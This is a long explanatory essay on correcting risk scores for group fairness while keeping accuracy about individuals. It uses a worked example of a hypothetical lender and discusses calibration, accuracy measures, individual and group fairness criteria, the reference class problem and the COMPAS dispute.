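# Correcting Scores for Group Fairness While Judging Individuals Accurately

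## What a score says about a person and what a group correction changes

Algorithmic scoring gives each person a number that predicts something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, commit another offence, fall ill or do a job well. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use these scores to help decide whom to approve, release, treat or interview. Average scores often differ between demographic groups, and so do the errors in them. An organisation that wants more similar results across groups can correct the scores or change how it uses them. However, a corrected score may be less accurate for an individual, or two people with the same record may receive different scores.

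Computer scientists began to define formal measures of fairness between groups in the mid-2000s, according to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019). Binns uses the example of an employer to show how fairness to groups and fairness to individuals can seem to conflict. The employer uses a model to choose candidates for interview, finds that it favours men, and corrects it. A man who then doesn't get an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications did.

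### Scores, outcomes and cut-offs

Credit scores are the most familiar example. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What is a credit score?* describes one as a forecast of how a person will handle credit that a company computes from their credit reports. VantageScore 4.0, a common American version, runs from 300 to 850 and forecasts whether the person will fall 90 days or more behind on any account within two years. Many other scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, where 0.8 means an 80% chance, and these are easier to check against what actually happens.

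The outcome is what the score is meant to predict, usually a yes or a no that nobody knows until later. Somebody has to choose a recorded quantity to stand for it, and can choose badly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to find patients in need of extra help. The score predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Because access to care was unequal, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

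In the simplest case, a probability comes from counting. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare an ideal score to a lookup table. The diabetes score for a person who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms would be the share of people of that height and weight who have the disease. Real datasets include too few people to fill every cell of such a table, so machine learning estimates the values from patterns in past cases.

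A group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as race or sex, and its base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. If 32 of a group's 100 loan applicants repay, the base rate is 32%.

A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a cut-off, the score above which it approves an application. The best cut-off depends on what mistakes cost. A lender that loses far more on an unpaid loan than it earns on a repaid one will want a high cut-off. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, argue for judging the score separately from the decision, partly because developers may not know the cut-off when they build the score and it may change afterwards.

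### Two hundred loan applicants

A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B. Each applicant's score is their chance of repayment, and the applicants' records are so simple that only two scores occur.

| Group | Score 0.8 | Of these, repay | Score 0.2 | Of these, repay | All who repay | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
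| B | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 32 of 100 | 0.32 |
| Both | 70 | 56 | 130 | 26 | 82 of 200 | 0.41 |

These scores are calibrated, which means that among people given a score s, a share s have the outcome. Of the 70 people who score 0.8, 56 (80%) repay. The scores are also calibrated within groups, since 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay in both A (40 of 50) and B (16 of 20).

Calibration in the whole population would not have guaranteed this. Suppose that 45 of the 50 high scorers in A had repaid and only 11 of the 20 in B. The total would still be 56 of 70, or 80%, but people with a score of 0.8 would have repaid at a rate of 90% in A and 55% in B. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the size of such a failure by the difference between the groups' rates at each score, which is 35 percentage points here. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan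 (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, argue that the difference matters in practice because a lender who knew of it would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

The invented lender has no such incentive, because each score is right on average for the people who receive it in either group. Yet the average score is 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender approves 50 applicants from A and 20 from B. The averages differ because the groups repay at different rates. If a share s of the people at every score s repay, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who repay, so its average score equals its base rate. Calibrated scores can therefore have equal averages only where the groups repay at equal rates.

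Should the lender leave the gap alone, since each score is right on average, or narrow it? If the lender narrows the gap, how much precision about individual applicants does it lose, and which applicants are worse off?

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average VantageScore was 719 for White and 621 for Black individuals. A score such as 650 is not a probability, so they could only use a weaker test, checking whether people with the same score fell behind on payments equally often in each group. The rates differed. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White individuals fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years. The company behind VantageScore had earlier found no such difference, but it had used the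 racial make-up of ZIP codes instead of each person's own race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the company's result and traced the disagreement mainly to its use of ZIP codes.

*Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction from an earlier version of the same study. Among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records before and after the scoring date, Black consumers scored on average more than 30 points below White consumers. So Black borrowers as a group are riskier than their scores suggest, even though those who always pay get lower scores than White borrowers who always pay.

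### What 0.8 means for one applicant

A score of 0.8 describes applicants with the same record as a group. Any one of them will either repay or not, and neither outcome can show that 0.8 was the right number for that person. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people who share all their recorded features look identical to the scorer, however else they differ. Of the 130 applicants who score 0.2, 26 will repay, but the lender can't tell from its files which ones.

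Collecting more data about each person does not show whether their score is right. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) points out that when records include a patient's whole genome or a borrower's browsing history, every record is unique, so there are no groups of identical people whose outcomes can be counted. Even if each person has a true probability, outcomes alone will not reveal it. The lender would see about 40 repayments whether each of the 50 high scorers in A had an 80% chance of repaying or 40 of them were certain to repay and 10 were certain not to.

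*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that a probability is something a model constructs, not a property of the event. Its example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. On this account, she was right to take the figure as her own risk, though it depended on the model.

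In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) uses a related point against a common defence of calibration within groups, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu objects that everybody belongs to many groups. Suppose 40 of the 80 low scorers in B have steady jobs, and 12 of those 40 repay, compared with 4 of the other 40. The scores in B remain calibrated, since 16 of 80 is still 20%. But the repayment rate is 30% for low scorers with steady jobs and 10% for the rest, and it is unclear which figure is right for a particular applicant. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

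Checking more groups does not remove the problem completely. Unless a score predicts perfectly, one can always define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong, such as the 26 low scorers who repay. Hu infers that calibration by race, for example, cannot by itself determine how strong a score is as evidence about one member of that race. That seems right about individuals, but the practical point Kleinberg and colleagues make still holds, because a lender who sees miscalibration between A and B has a reason to look at an applicant's group.

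Scores can also be calibrated while containing almost no information about individuals. Petersen and colleagues give the extreme case, in which everyone's score is their group's base rate. The invented lender could give everyone in A a score of 0.50 and everyone in B a score of 0.32. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but an applicant in B with an excellent record would get the same score as one with a terrible record.

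### Two kinds of precision about individuals

Judging each individual precisely can mean two things. One is predicting accurately, so that each person's score is as close as possible to what that person goes on to do. The other is giving similar scores or decisions to people who are alike in relevant respects, which computer scientists call individual fairness.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness mathematically. Its method needs a measure of the distance between any two people for the task at hand, such as how much they differ in creditworthiness. The difference in how two people are treated must not exceed the distance between them. Two applicants at distance zero must have the same chance of approval, while two who are far apart may have very different chances.

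A score can treat similar people alike and still predict poorly. Giving every applicant the same number does this, but it is useless for telling good borrowers from bad. Better prediction can also require treating similar people differently. US credit scores are not allowed to use race. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the scores did use the predictive information in race, and repayment behaviour stayed the same, the gap between Black and White average scores would grow from 100 points to about 130. The scores would predict missed payments better, but people of different races with identical credit files would receive different scores.

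Individual fairness depends heavily on how the distance between people is measured. Dwork and colleagues regard finding a suitable measure as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They expect it to be society's best current approximation, open to public debate and perhaps imposed by a regulator. Binns uses college admissions to show how the choice of measure affects what counts as fair. Suppose a panel agrees that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American entrance test, by an average of 100 points. It can then count a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. Under this measure, an adjustment that looked like favouritism treats similar applicants similarly, and Binns concludes that group and individual fairness do not conflict in principle.

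Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion by keeping the measure of similarity between people fixed. If that measure ignores group membership and the original scores differ between groups, any adjustment that makes the scores independent of group must give different scores to at least two people who started with the same one. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, which differ on whether disadvantage that comes with belonging to a group should count when deciding who is similar to whom. That is a moral question as well as an empirical one.

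Some people want each case assessed on its own facts, without generalising from other people. Binns calls this individual justice and notes that no scoring model can provide it, because a model gives the same result to everyone with the same features.

### What a correction changes and where it can act

A crude correction can reduce both kinds of precision. Suppose the lender adds 0.18 to every score in B, so that 0.8 becomes 0.98 and 0.2 becomes 0.38. This raises the average in B to 0.50, the same as in A. Repayment has not changed, so people in B who score 0.98 still repay 80% of the time and those who score 0.38 still repay 20% of the time. Applicants with the same weak record now score 0.2 in A and 0.38 in B. If the lender keeps its cut-off at 0.5, it still approves 50 people from A and 20 from B, so the correction changes no decisions.

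Other corrections act at other points:

- The score: the scorer recalculates finished scores, usually by a different rule for each group.
- The cut-off: the lender leaves the scores as they are and requires a different minimum from each group.
- The inputs: the developer changes what information the score may use, including whether it is group-aware (may use group membership) or group-blind (may not).
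- The training: the developer adds a penalty for differences between groups to the quantity that the model minimises as it learns from past cases.
- The data or the predicted target: the developer reweights or repairs the past records, or picks a different outcome to predict, such as illness instead of cost.

Researchers usually sort group corrections by stage: pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the finished scores or cut-offs. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues that counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing. Post-processing works on any finished model, so a bank that buys its scores from someone else can still use it.

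## Measuring how accurately a score judges individuals

To know how much a correction reduces accuracy, the lender first needs to know how accurate its original scores were. Counting correct predictions is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Slobogin (2026) points out in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that predicting no offender will commit another violent crime would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group, but would be useless to a court trying to identify the most dangerous people. Statisticians prefer measures that use the scores themselves, and four are common.

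### Four measures of accuracy

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

Here s is a person's score, y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of people. In the invented population, an applicant who scores 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if they repay and 0.64 if they default. The 70 high scorers add 56 × 0.04 + 14 × 0.64 = 11.2. The 130 low scorers add 26 × 0.64 + 104 × 0.04 = 20.8. The total is 32, and dividing by 200 gives 0.16.

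Whether a Brier score of 0.16 is good depends on the population. If the lender gave all 200 applicants the overall base rate of 0.41, it would get 0.2419, so using its records removes about a third of the error. Where only 2% of people have the outcome, giving everyone 0.02 produces a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks very good even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals at all.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. The lender has 82 × 118 = 9,676 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer scores higher in 5,824 of them and the two tie in 3,488, so the AUC is (5,824 + 1,744) / 9,676, or 0.78. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. According to Slobogin, methods of assessing the risk of reoffending generally have AUCs above 0.6, but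 very few exceed 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. A tool that overestimates everyone's risk can still have a high AUC. Many evaluations report nothing else. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from forensic psychiatric hospitals, and 41 of those studies reported only the AUC.

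Calibration error measures what AUC misses. A common version takes the gap between each score s and the share r(s) of people with that score who have the outcome, then averages the gaps over everyone:

calibration error = Σ (n(s)/N) × |r(s) − s|

where n(s) is the number of people who score s. The lender's calibration error is zero. Real scores take many values, so analysts usually put neighbouring scores into bins and compare averages.

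This measure makes a score look less accurate for small groups than it is. If ten people each have an 80% chance of repaying, the share who repay will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, just by chance. With a thousand people, the average gap is about one point. Petersen and colleagues developed a version of the measure that reduces this bias, but results for small samples are still very uncertain. When they tested a model on records of young offenders in Catalonia, the margins of error for the smaller groups were so wide that they could draw almost no reliable conclusions about which groups the model was less accurate for.

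Scores that give everyone their group's base rate are calibrated, so calibration error can be low even when a lender has neglected to tell a group's members apart. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe how a lender's algorithm could concentrate on the groups where it can make the most money and give everyone in a poorer group the same low score, so that the group's creditworthy members are denied loans.

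The validity coefficient, which psychologists use to evaluate hiring tests, is the correlation between score and outcome:

r = covariance(s, y) / (SD(s) × SD(y))

where SD is the standard deviation. For calibrated scores the covariance equals the variance of the scores, so the lender's r is the square root of 0.0819 / 0.2419, or 0.58. Like AUC, the correlation ignores the level of the scores. It also depends on who is in the sample. If the lender approves only people who score 0.8, every borrower it can observe has the same score, and there is no correlation to calculate.

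The table compares the lender's scores with three worse versions of them.

| Scores | Brier score | AUC | Calibration error | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.1600 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.18 added to every score in B | 0.1762 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Every score halved | 0.2225 | 0.78 | 0.205 | 0.58 |
| Everyone given their group's base rate | 0.2338 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.18 |

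The first three rows have the same AUC, and the first and last have the same calibration error. Only the Brier score ranks the original above all the others.

AUC also needs care in comparisons between groups because it depends on how widely each group's risks are spread. The lender's AUC is 0.80 in A and 0.72 in B, although a score of 0.8 or 0.2 is equally reliable in both and the Brier score is 0.16 in both. AUC is lower in B because most people there share the same low score, so the score cannot rank them against each other. However, Petersen and colleagues favour AUC for comparing groups because it is unaffected by calibration and depends little on base rates.

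### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination here is the statistician's term for how well scores separate people who will have the outcome from people who won't, and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. The split is:

Brier score = variance of outcomes − variance of r(s) + average of (r(s) − s)²

The first term depends only on the population's base rate. With a base rate of 0.41, it is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.2419. The second term is discrimination, or how much repayment rates vary between scores, and the third is miscalibration.

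The lender's scores are calibrated, so the third term is zero and the second is the variance of the scores. Of the applicants, 35% score 0.39 above the average and 65% score 0.21 below it, so the variance is 0.35 × 0.39² + 0.65 × 0.21² = 0.0819. The Brier score is therefore 0.2419 − 0.0819 = 0.16, as before.

Adding 0.18 to the scores in B does not change discrimination, but it puts the scores of half the applicants 0.18 away from their true repayment rate. The extra error is 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0162, which equals the rise in the table. Giving everyone their group's base rate keeps calibration but cuts the discrimination term from 0.0819 to 0.0081.

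Two models can have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons. Petersen and colleagues imagine a model that gives slightly more than 0.5 to everyone who will have the outcome and slightly less than 0.5 to everyone who won't. It ranks people perfectly, but its Brier score is almost 0.25, about the same as giving everyone 0.5. This model needs only rescaling, while giving everyone 0.5 is useless for judging individuals. Anyone judging a correction should therefore look at both parts of the Brier score as well as the total.

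### Why nobody can observe a person's true risk

Ideally, we would compare each score with the person's true risk instead of with whether they repaid. But each applicant repays or defaults only once, and as the 50 high scorers in A showed, we can't tell from such outcomes whether people all had the same risk or whether some were certain to repay and the others certain to default.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that repeated observations of the same people would show whether each person has a 60% risk of reoffending or whether some are certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. If researchers could watch ten offenders over five separate periods, those whose behavior was certain would do the same thing every time, while those who each had a 60% risk would mostly have mixed records. Doctors can make such repeated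 observations of migraines or epileptic seizures, but a bank deciding on a first mortgage has no repeated outcomes to observe.

The other difficulty is that a person's risk depends on whom or what we compare them with. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but Karl then belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and usually P(fail | S₁) ≠ P(fail | S₂). This is the reference class problem that Hu raised against calibration.

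In medicine, too, valid methods that use different risk factors can give one patient very different risk estimates, as Stern (2010) notes in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*. Even models with equal overall accuracy may disagree about a particular person.

Dawid distinguishes an individual risk, which would belong to one person alone, from an "individualized" risk, which is the rate among people who share that person's recorded characteristics. Scoring systems produce individualized risks, which change when information is added. If the lender starts to use the job records from the earlier example, the score of 0.2 for the 80 low scorers in B splits into 0.3 for those with steady jobs and 0.1 for the rest. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the new one is more accurate, lowering the Brier score for those 80 people from 0.16 to 0.15.

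Dawid also tried starting with forecasts for individuals and requiring them to match the frequencies in groups. If two weather forecasters have the same information, and each is calibrated on every set of days one could select with it, such as Tuesdays after two wet days, their forecasts must converge as the days go on. Group frequencies therefore determine individual forecasts, but only in the limit and only relative to the information used, and no method can guarantee forecasts that are calibrated on every such set.

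He concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, so nobody should judge forecasters by how close their forecasts come to such risks. One can instead test whether the forecasts agree with outcomes in suitably chosen groups. He adds that using more detail makes forecasts potentially sharper but harder to get right, and that a court might sensibly settle for a few simple characteristics. So for the lender, accuracy about individuals has to mean accuracy given the information in the file.

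### The dispute over margins of error

Forensic psychologists have argued about this since 2007, when Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke criticized the statistical tools that courts and hospitals use to assess violent offenders. One was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people had committed further violence. According to Imrey and Dawid, the three psychologists calculated a 95% margin of error of 27% to 44% for the category, but 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

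To get the second range, they took a standard formula for a proportion observed in n people and set n to 1. They defended this with a card game in which a player wins unless the card is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals the player should win 74% to 76% of the time, but for a single deal their formula gives a range of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the player's success rate on a single deal is either 0% or 100%, which no such interval usefully describes. The chance of winning is still 75%, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds.

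Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that if all one knows about a man is his category, it is unclear what his "individual risk" could be apart from the category's rate. They also thought it made no sense to put 1 into a formula when the data came from n people. In their *Authors' reply* (2007), Hart, Michie and Cooke admitted that the method was improvised and blamed the developers of the tools for using statistical methods that ruled out a better one, but they held to their conclusion. They wrote that if the margins of error for individuals weren't large, then they were unknown or incalculable, which was also unacceptable.

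Imrey and Dawid showed that the improvised intervals fail even as 95% intervals. For a man whose true risk is 20%, the formula with n = 1 gives a range of about 0 to 79% if he doesn't reoffend, which includes 20%. If he does, it gives about 21% to 100%, which doesn't. Since he has an 80% chance of not reoffending, the interval includes his true risk only 80% of the time.

In 2013 Hart and Cooke tried a standard statistical model of 90 sex offenders and again found wide, overlapping ranges. Imrey and Dawid answer that these ranges were margins of error for the group of people who share a score, not for individuals. Such ranges narrow as data accumulate. If 13% of 100,000 offenders reoffended, the range would be 12.8% to 13.2%.

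Hart and his colleagues thought that tools built with suitable statistical methods would make it possible to calculate a margin of error for a truly individual risk, while Imrey and Dawid hold that no method can produce one from a single outcome per person. The two sides also disagree about whether a decision-maker needs one. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argues that they don't, by recasting the VRAG figures as draws from nine jars of pennies. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, a character called Mary puts a value of 17 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the next penny comes from the Denver mint. The next penny either comes from Denver or doesn't, but that gives her no reason to ignore the earlier draws.

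Mossman has the better argument about decisions. Ignoring the category's rate wouldn't reveal anyone's individual risk, and a clinician's opinion would have no valid margin of error either. Some American judges have gone further than Hart and his colleagues. One Minnesota Supreme Court justice called statistics about other people's violence irrelevant to a particular defendant. Slobogin replies that this reasoning would also bar experts from testifying about the typical symptoms of schizophrenia. But he does want courts to stop experts from asserting that a particular defendant will reoffend, because a 35% rate among similar people doesn't support that claim.

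### Measuring whether similar people are treated alike

None of these measures shows whether two similar applicants got similar treatment. The condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed for this is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between two people, M(x) is the set of chances that person x has of each result, and D is the distance between two such sets. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences in the chances. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate the condition with two users of a system that has three possible results. One user's chances are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 and the other's are 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. Half of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 is 0.01, so the two users must be at least 0.01 apart.

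When the only results are approval and refusal, D is the difference in the chance of approval, and ordinary cut-offs often violate the condition. Suppose the lender uses the difference between two applicants' scores as the distance between them. People who score 0.8 and 0.2 are then 0.6 apart, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves everyone who scored 0.8 and no one who scored 0.2, so their chances of approval differ by 1. A lender that always approved people who scored 0.8 would have to use a lottery that gave people who scored 0.2 at least a 40% chance of approval. Treating everyone identically also satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the rule that satisfies it with the smallest loss to the decision-maker.

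Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced a measure that is easier to compute on real data, called consistency. It compares each person's result with the average result of the k people most like them:

consistency = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |person's score − average score of their k nearest neighbours|

A consistency of 1 means that everyone's score matches their neighbours' scores. The software package fairdo uses five neighbours by default. Because consistency is an average, it can be high even when a few people's scores are far from their neighbours'.

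A third test switches the group in an applicant's file from B to A, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. Benítez-Peña and colleagues require that f(x, A) and f(x, B) differ by no more than a small amount ε, where f is the model and x is the rest of the file. They treat this as a special case of the Lipschitz condition, in which two people who differ only in their group count as very close. The lender's original scores pass, and so does any other group-blind score, even one that uses a postcode that reveals the applicant's group almost perfectly. The scores with 0.18 added in B fail because switching the group changes them by 0.18, which shows how evening out groups can conflict with treating similar people alike.

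The Lipschitz and consistency tests need a measure of similarity, and a small change in it can reverse the result. Consider four applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | $30,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ben | $30,000 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Cara | $60,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dan | $60,000 | 3 | 0.2 |

Suppose the distance between two applicants is their difference in income plus a fixed dollar amount for each missed payment by which they differ. If that amount is $5,000, Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben, who is $15,000 away, while Cara is $30,000 away. Cara's nearest neighbour is Dan. The scores in each pair differ by 0.6, so consistency with one neighbour is 0.4. If the amount is $15,000, Ana's nearest neighbour is Cara and Ben's is Dan. The scores in each of these pairs match, so consistency is 1, even though no applicant's score has changed. The nearest neighbours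 switch at $10,000 per missed payment.

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues more broadly against individual fairness in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). He argues that similar treatment can't be enough for fairness, since a lender can treat everyone equally badly. Minimising the lender's losses, as Dwork and colleagues do, rules out some pointless uniform rules, but it protects applicants only as far as their interests match the lender's.

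Fleisher also warns that a similarity measure learned from people's judgements may absorb their biases. Procaccia and de Raaij mention one idea for which this is a real risk: asking random people how similar two individuals seem and training a model on the answers. Dwork and colleagues propose making the measure public as a safeguard. Lenders and universities already compare people by their own measures, and people can at least challenge a published one.

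He also objects that the method can't define fairness, because someone must first decide which differences between people matter morally. Dwork and colleagues largely accept the premise. They take the measure as given, and their mathematics works whether or not it is the right one. Group measures also require moral choices about which groups and which errors count.

Finally, Fleisher argues that some of the values at stake can't be put on a common scale, which makes a single measure of distance impossible for many tasks. This seems too pessimistic for the four loan applicants, because past loans can show how much income offsets a missed payment in predicting repayment. The argument is much more persuasive for a university weighing talent against hardship, because no later outcome could show how much weight each should get. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several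 for reducing bias and shouldn't take priority over the others.

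## Measuring how evenly a score treats groups

Individual fairness compares one applicant with another. Group measures compare averages or rates, and they differ mainly in whose. A lender can compare everyone in A with everyone in B, only the people who repaid, or only the people who received the same score. These figures describe the invented lender's 200 applicants, with a cut-off of 0.5:

| Measure | A | B |
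| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Applicants approved | 50% | 20% |
| Average score of people who repay | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of people who default | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Repayers approved (true positive rate) | 80% | 50% |
| Defaulters approved (false positive rate) | 20% | 6% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |

Only the last row is equal.

### Comparing everyone in each group

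Demographic parity requires scores or selection rates to be distributed alike in every group. The simplest measure of how far scores depart from it is the mean gap, the difference between the groups' average scores, which is 0.18 here. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions. It is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's:

W = ∫ |F_A(s) − F_B(s)| ds

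where F_A(s) is the share of A with a score of s or less. Between 0.2 and 0.8 that share is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B, so W = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the same as the mean gap.

The two measures give opposite results for the crude correction that adds 0.18 to every score in B. The mean gap falls to zero, but nobody in A has B's new scores of 0.38 and 0.98. To match A, 50 people in B would have to move from 0.38 down to 0.2, 30 from 0.38 up to 0.8, and 20 from 0.98 down to 0.8. The average move is 0.252, up from 0.18 before the correction, so the groups are less alike by this measure.

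For decisions, the usual measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The lender's ratio for B is 20% / 50% = 0.4. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the difference to be statistically significant, following the regulators' guidance. Their test is:

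z = (p_A − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

where p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. The lender's z is 4.4.

An impact ratio describes a score at only one cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the lender would approve everyone and the ratio would be 1. The ratio also doesn't depend on who repays, so a lender could get an acceptable ratio by approving people in B at random. Petersen and colleagues suggest accounting for outcomes by dividing a group's share of the people selected by its share of the people who have the outcome. B has 32 of the 82 repayers (39%) but only 20 of the 70 approved applicants (29%), so its ratio is 0.73. Petersen and colleagues average this ratio over many cut-offs, counting any value above 1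 as 1.

### Comparing people with the same outcome

Balance requires people with the same outcome to receive the same average score whatever their group:

average s in A given y = average s in B given y, for y = 1 and for y = 0

The lender's scores fail this among repayers, who average 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, and among defaulters, who average 0.32 and 0.24.

Equalized odds applies the same idea to decisions:

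P(approved | y, A) = P(approved | y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same across groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay, but only 50% of those in group B. Creditworthy applicants from B are then two and a half times as likely to be refused. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement, also rules out this difference but allows approval rates to differ among applicants who would default.

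A real lender would struggle to calculate these rates because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate those outcomes or approve some low scorers as an experiment.

### Comparing people with the same score

As a formula, calibration within groups is:

P(y = 1 | s, A) = P(y = 1 | s, B) = s, for every score s

Predictive parity asks for something similar after the lender has applied its cut-off:

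P(y = 1 | approved, A) = P(y = 1 | approved, B)

Everyone the lender approves scored 0.8, so its calibrated scores also give it predictive parity. The scores fail balance, however, because no imperfect score can be both calibrated and balanced when the groups' base rates differ.

### Comparing how well the score ranks people

The lender's AUCs of 0.80 in A and 0.72 in B never compare a person in A with a person in B, although lenders rank all their applicants together. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, therefore propose a cross-group AUC, which they call xAUC:

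xAUC(A, B) = P(score of a random repayer in A > score of a random defaulter in B)

In the invented population, xAUC(A, B) is 0.87 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.65, with ties counted as half. A good borrower from B is therefore much less likely to outrank a bad borrower from A than a good borrower from A is to outrank a bad borrower from B.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) lists another version, which compares each group's repayers with defaulters from the whole population. This gives 0.84 for group A and 0.69 for group B.

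A cross-group gap shows which group's good borrowers lose most from the imperfect information in the files. It doesn't show that anyone's score is wrong. The lender's scores are calibrated within groups, and the gap arises because more of the people in A, including those who default, have records that lead to a score of 0.8.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For the ProPublica investigation *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The article opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery. Borden scored 8 and Prater scored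 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts needed to check for a pattern, since two cases can't establish one. The tool's developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk" and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

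| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled low risk | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

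Angwin and colleagues concluded from the top two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, and White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been labelled low risk.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, argued that the tool was about equally accurate for both groups and that a given label meant roughly the same thing for each. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Equivant objected that the journalists chose statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

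Both sides' figures were correct. When COMPAS labelled someone higher risk, the label was wrong about 37% of the time for Black defendants and 41% for White defendants, so it was similarly reliable for both groups. But COMPAS gave that label to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants. As a result, among people who did not reoffend, it labelled a much larger share of Black defendants than White defendants higher risk.

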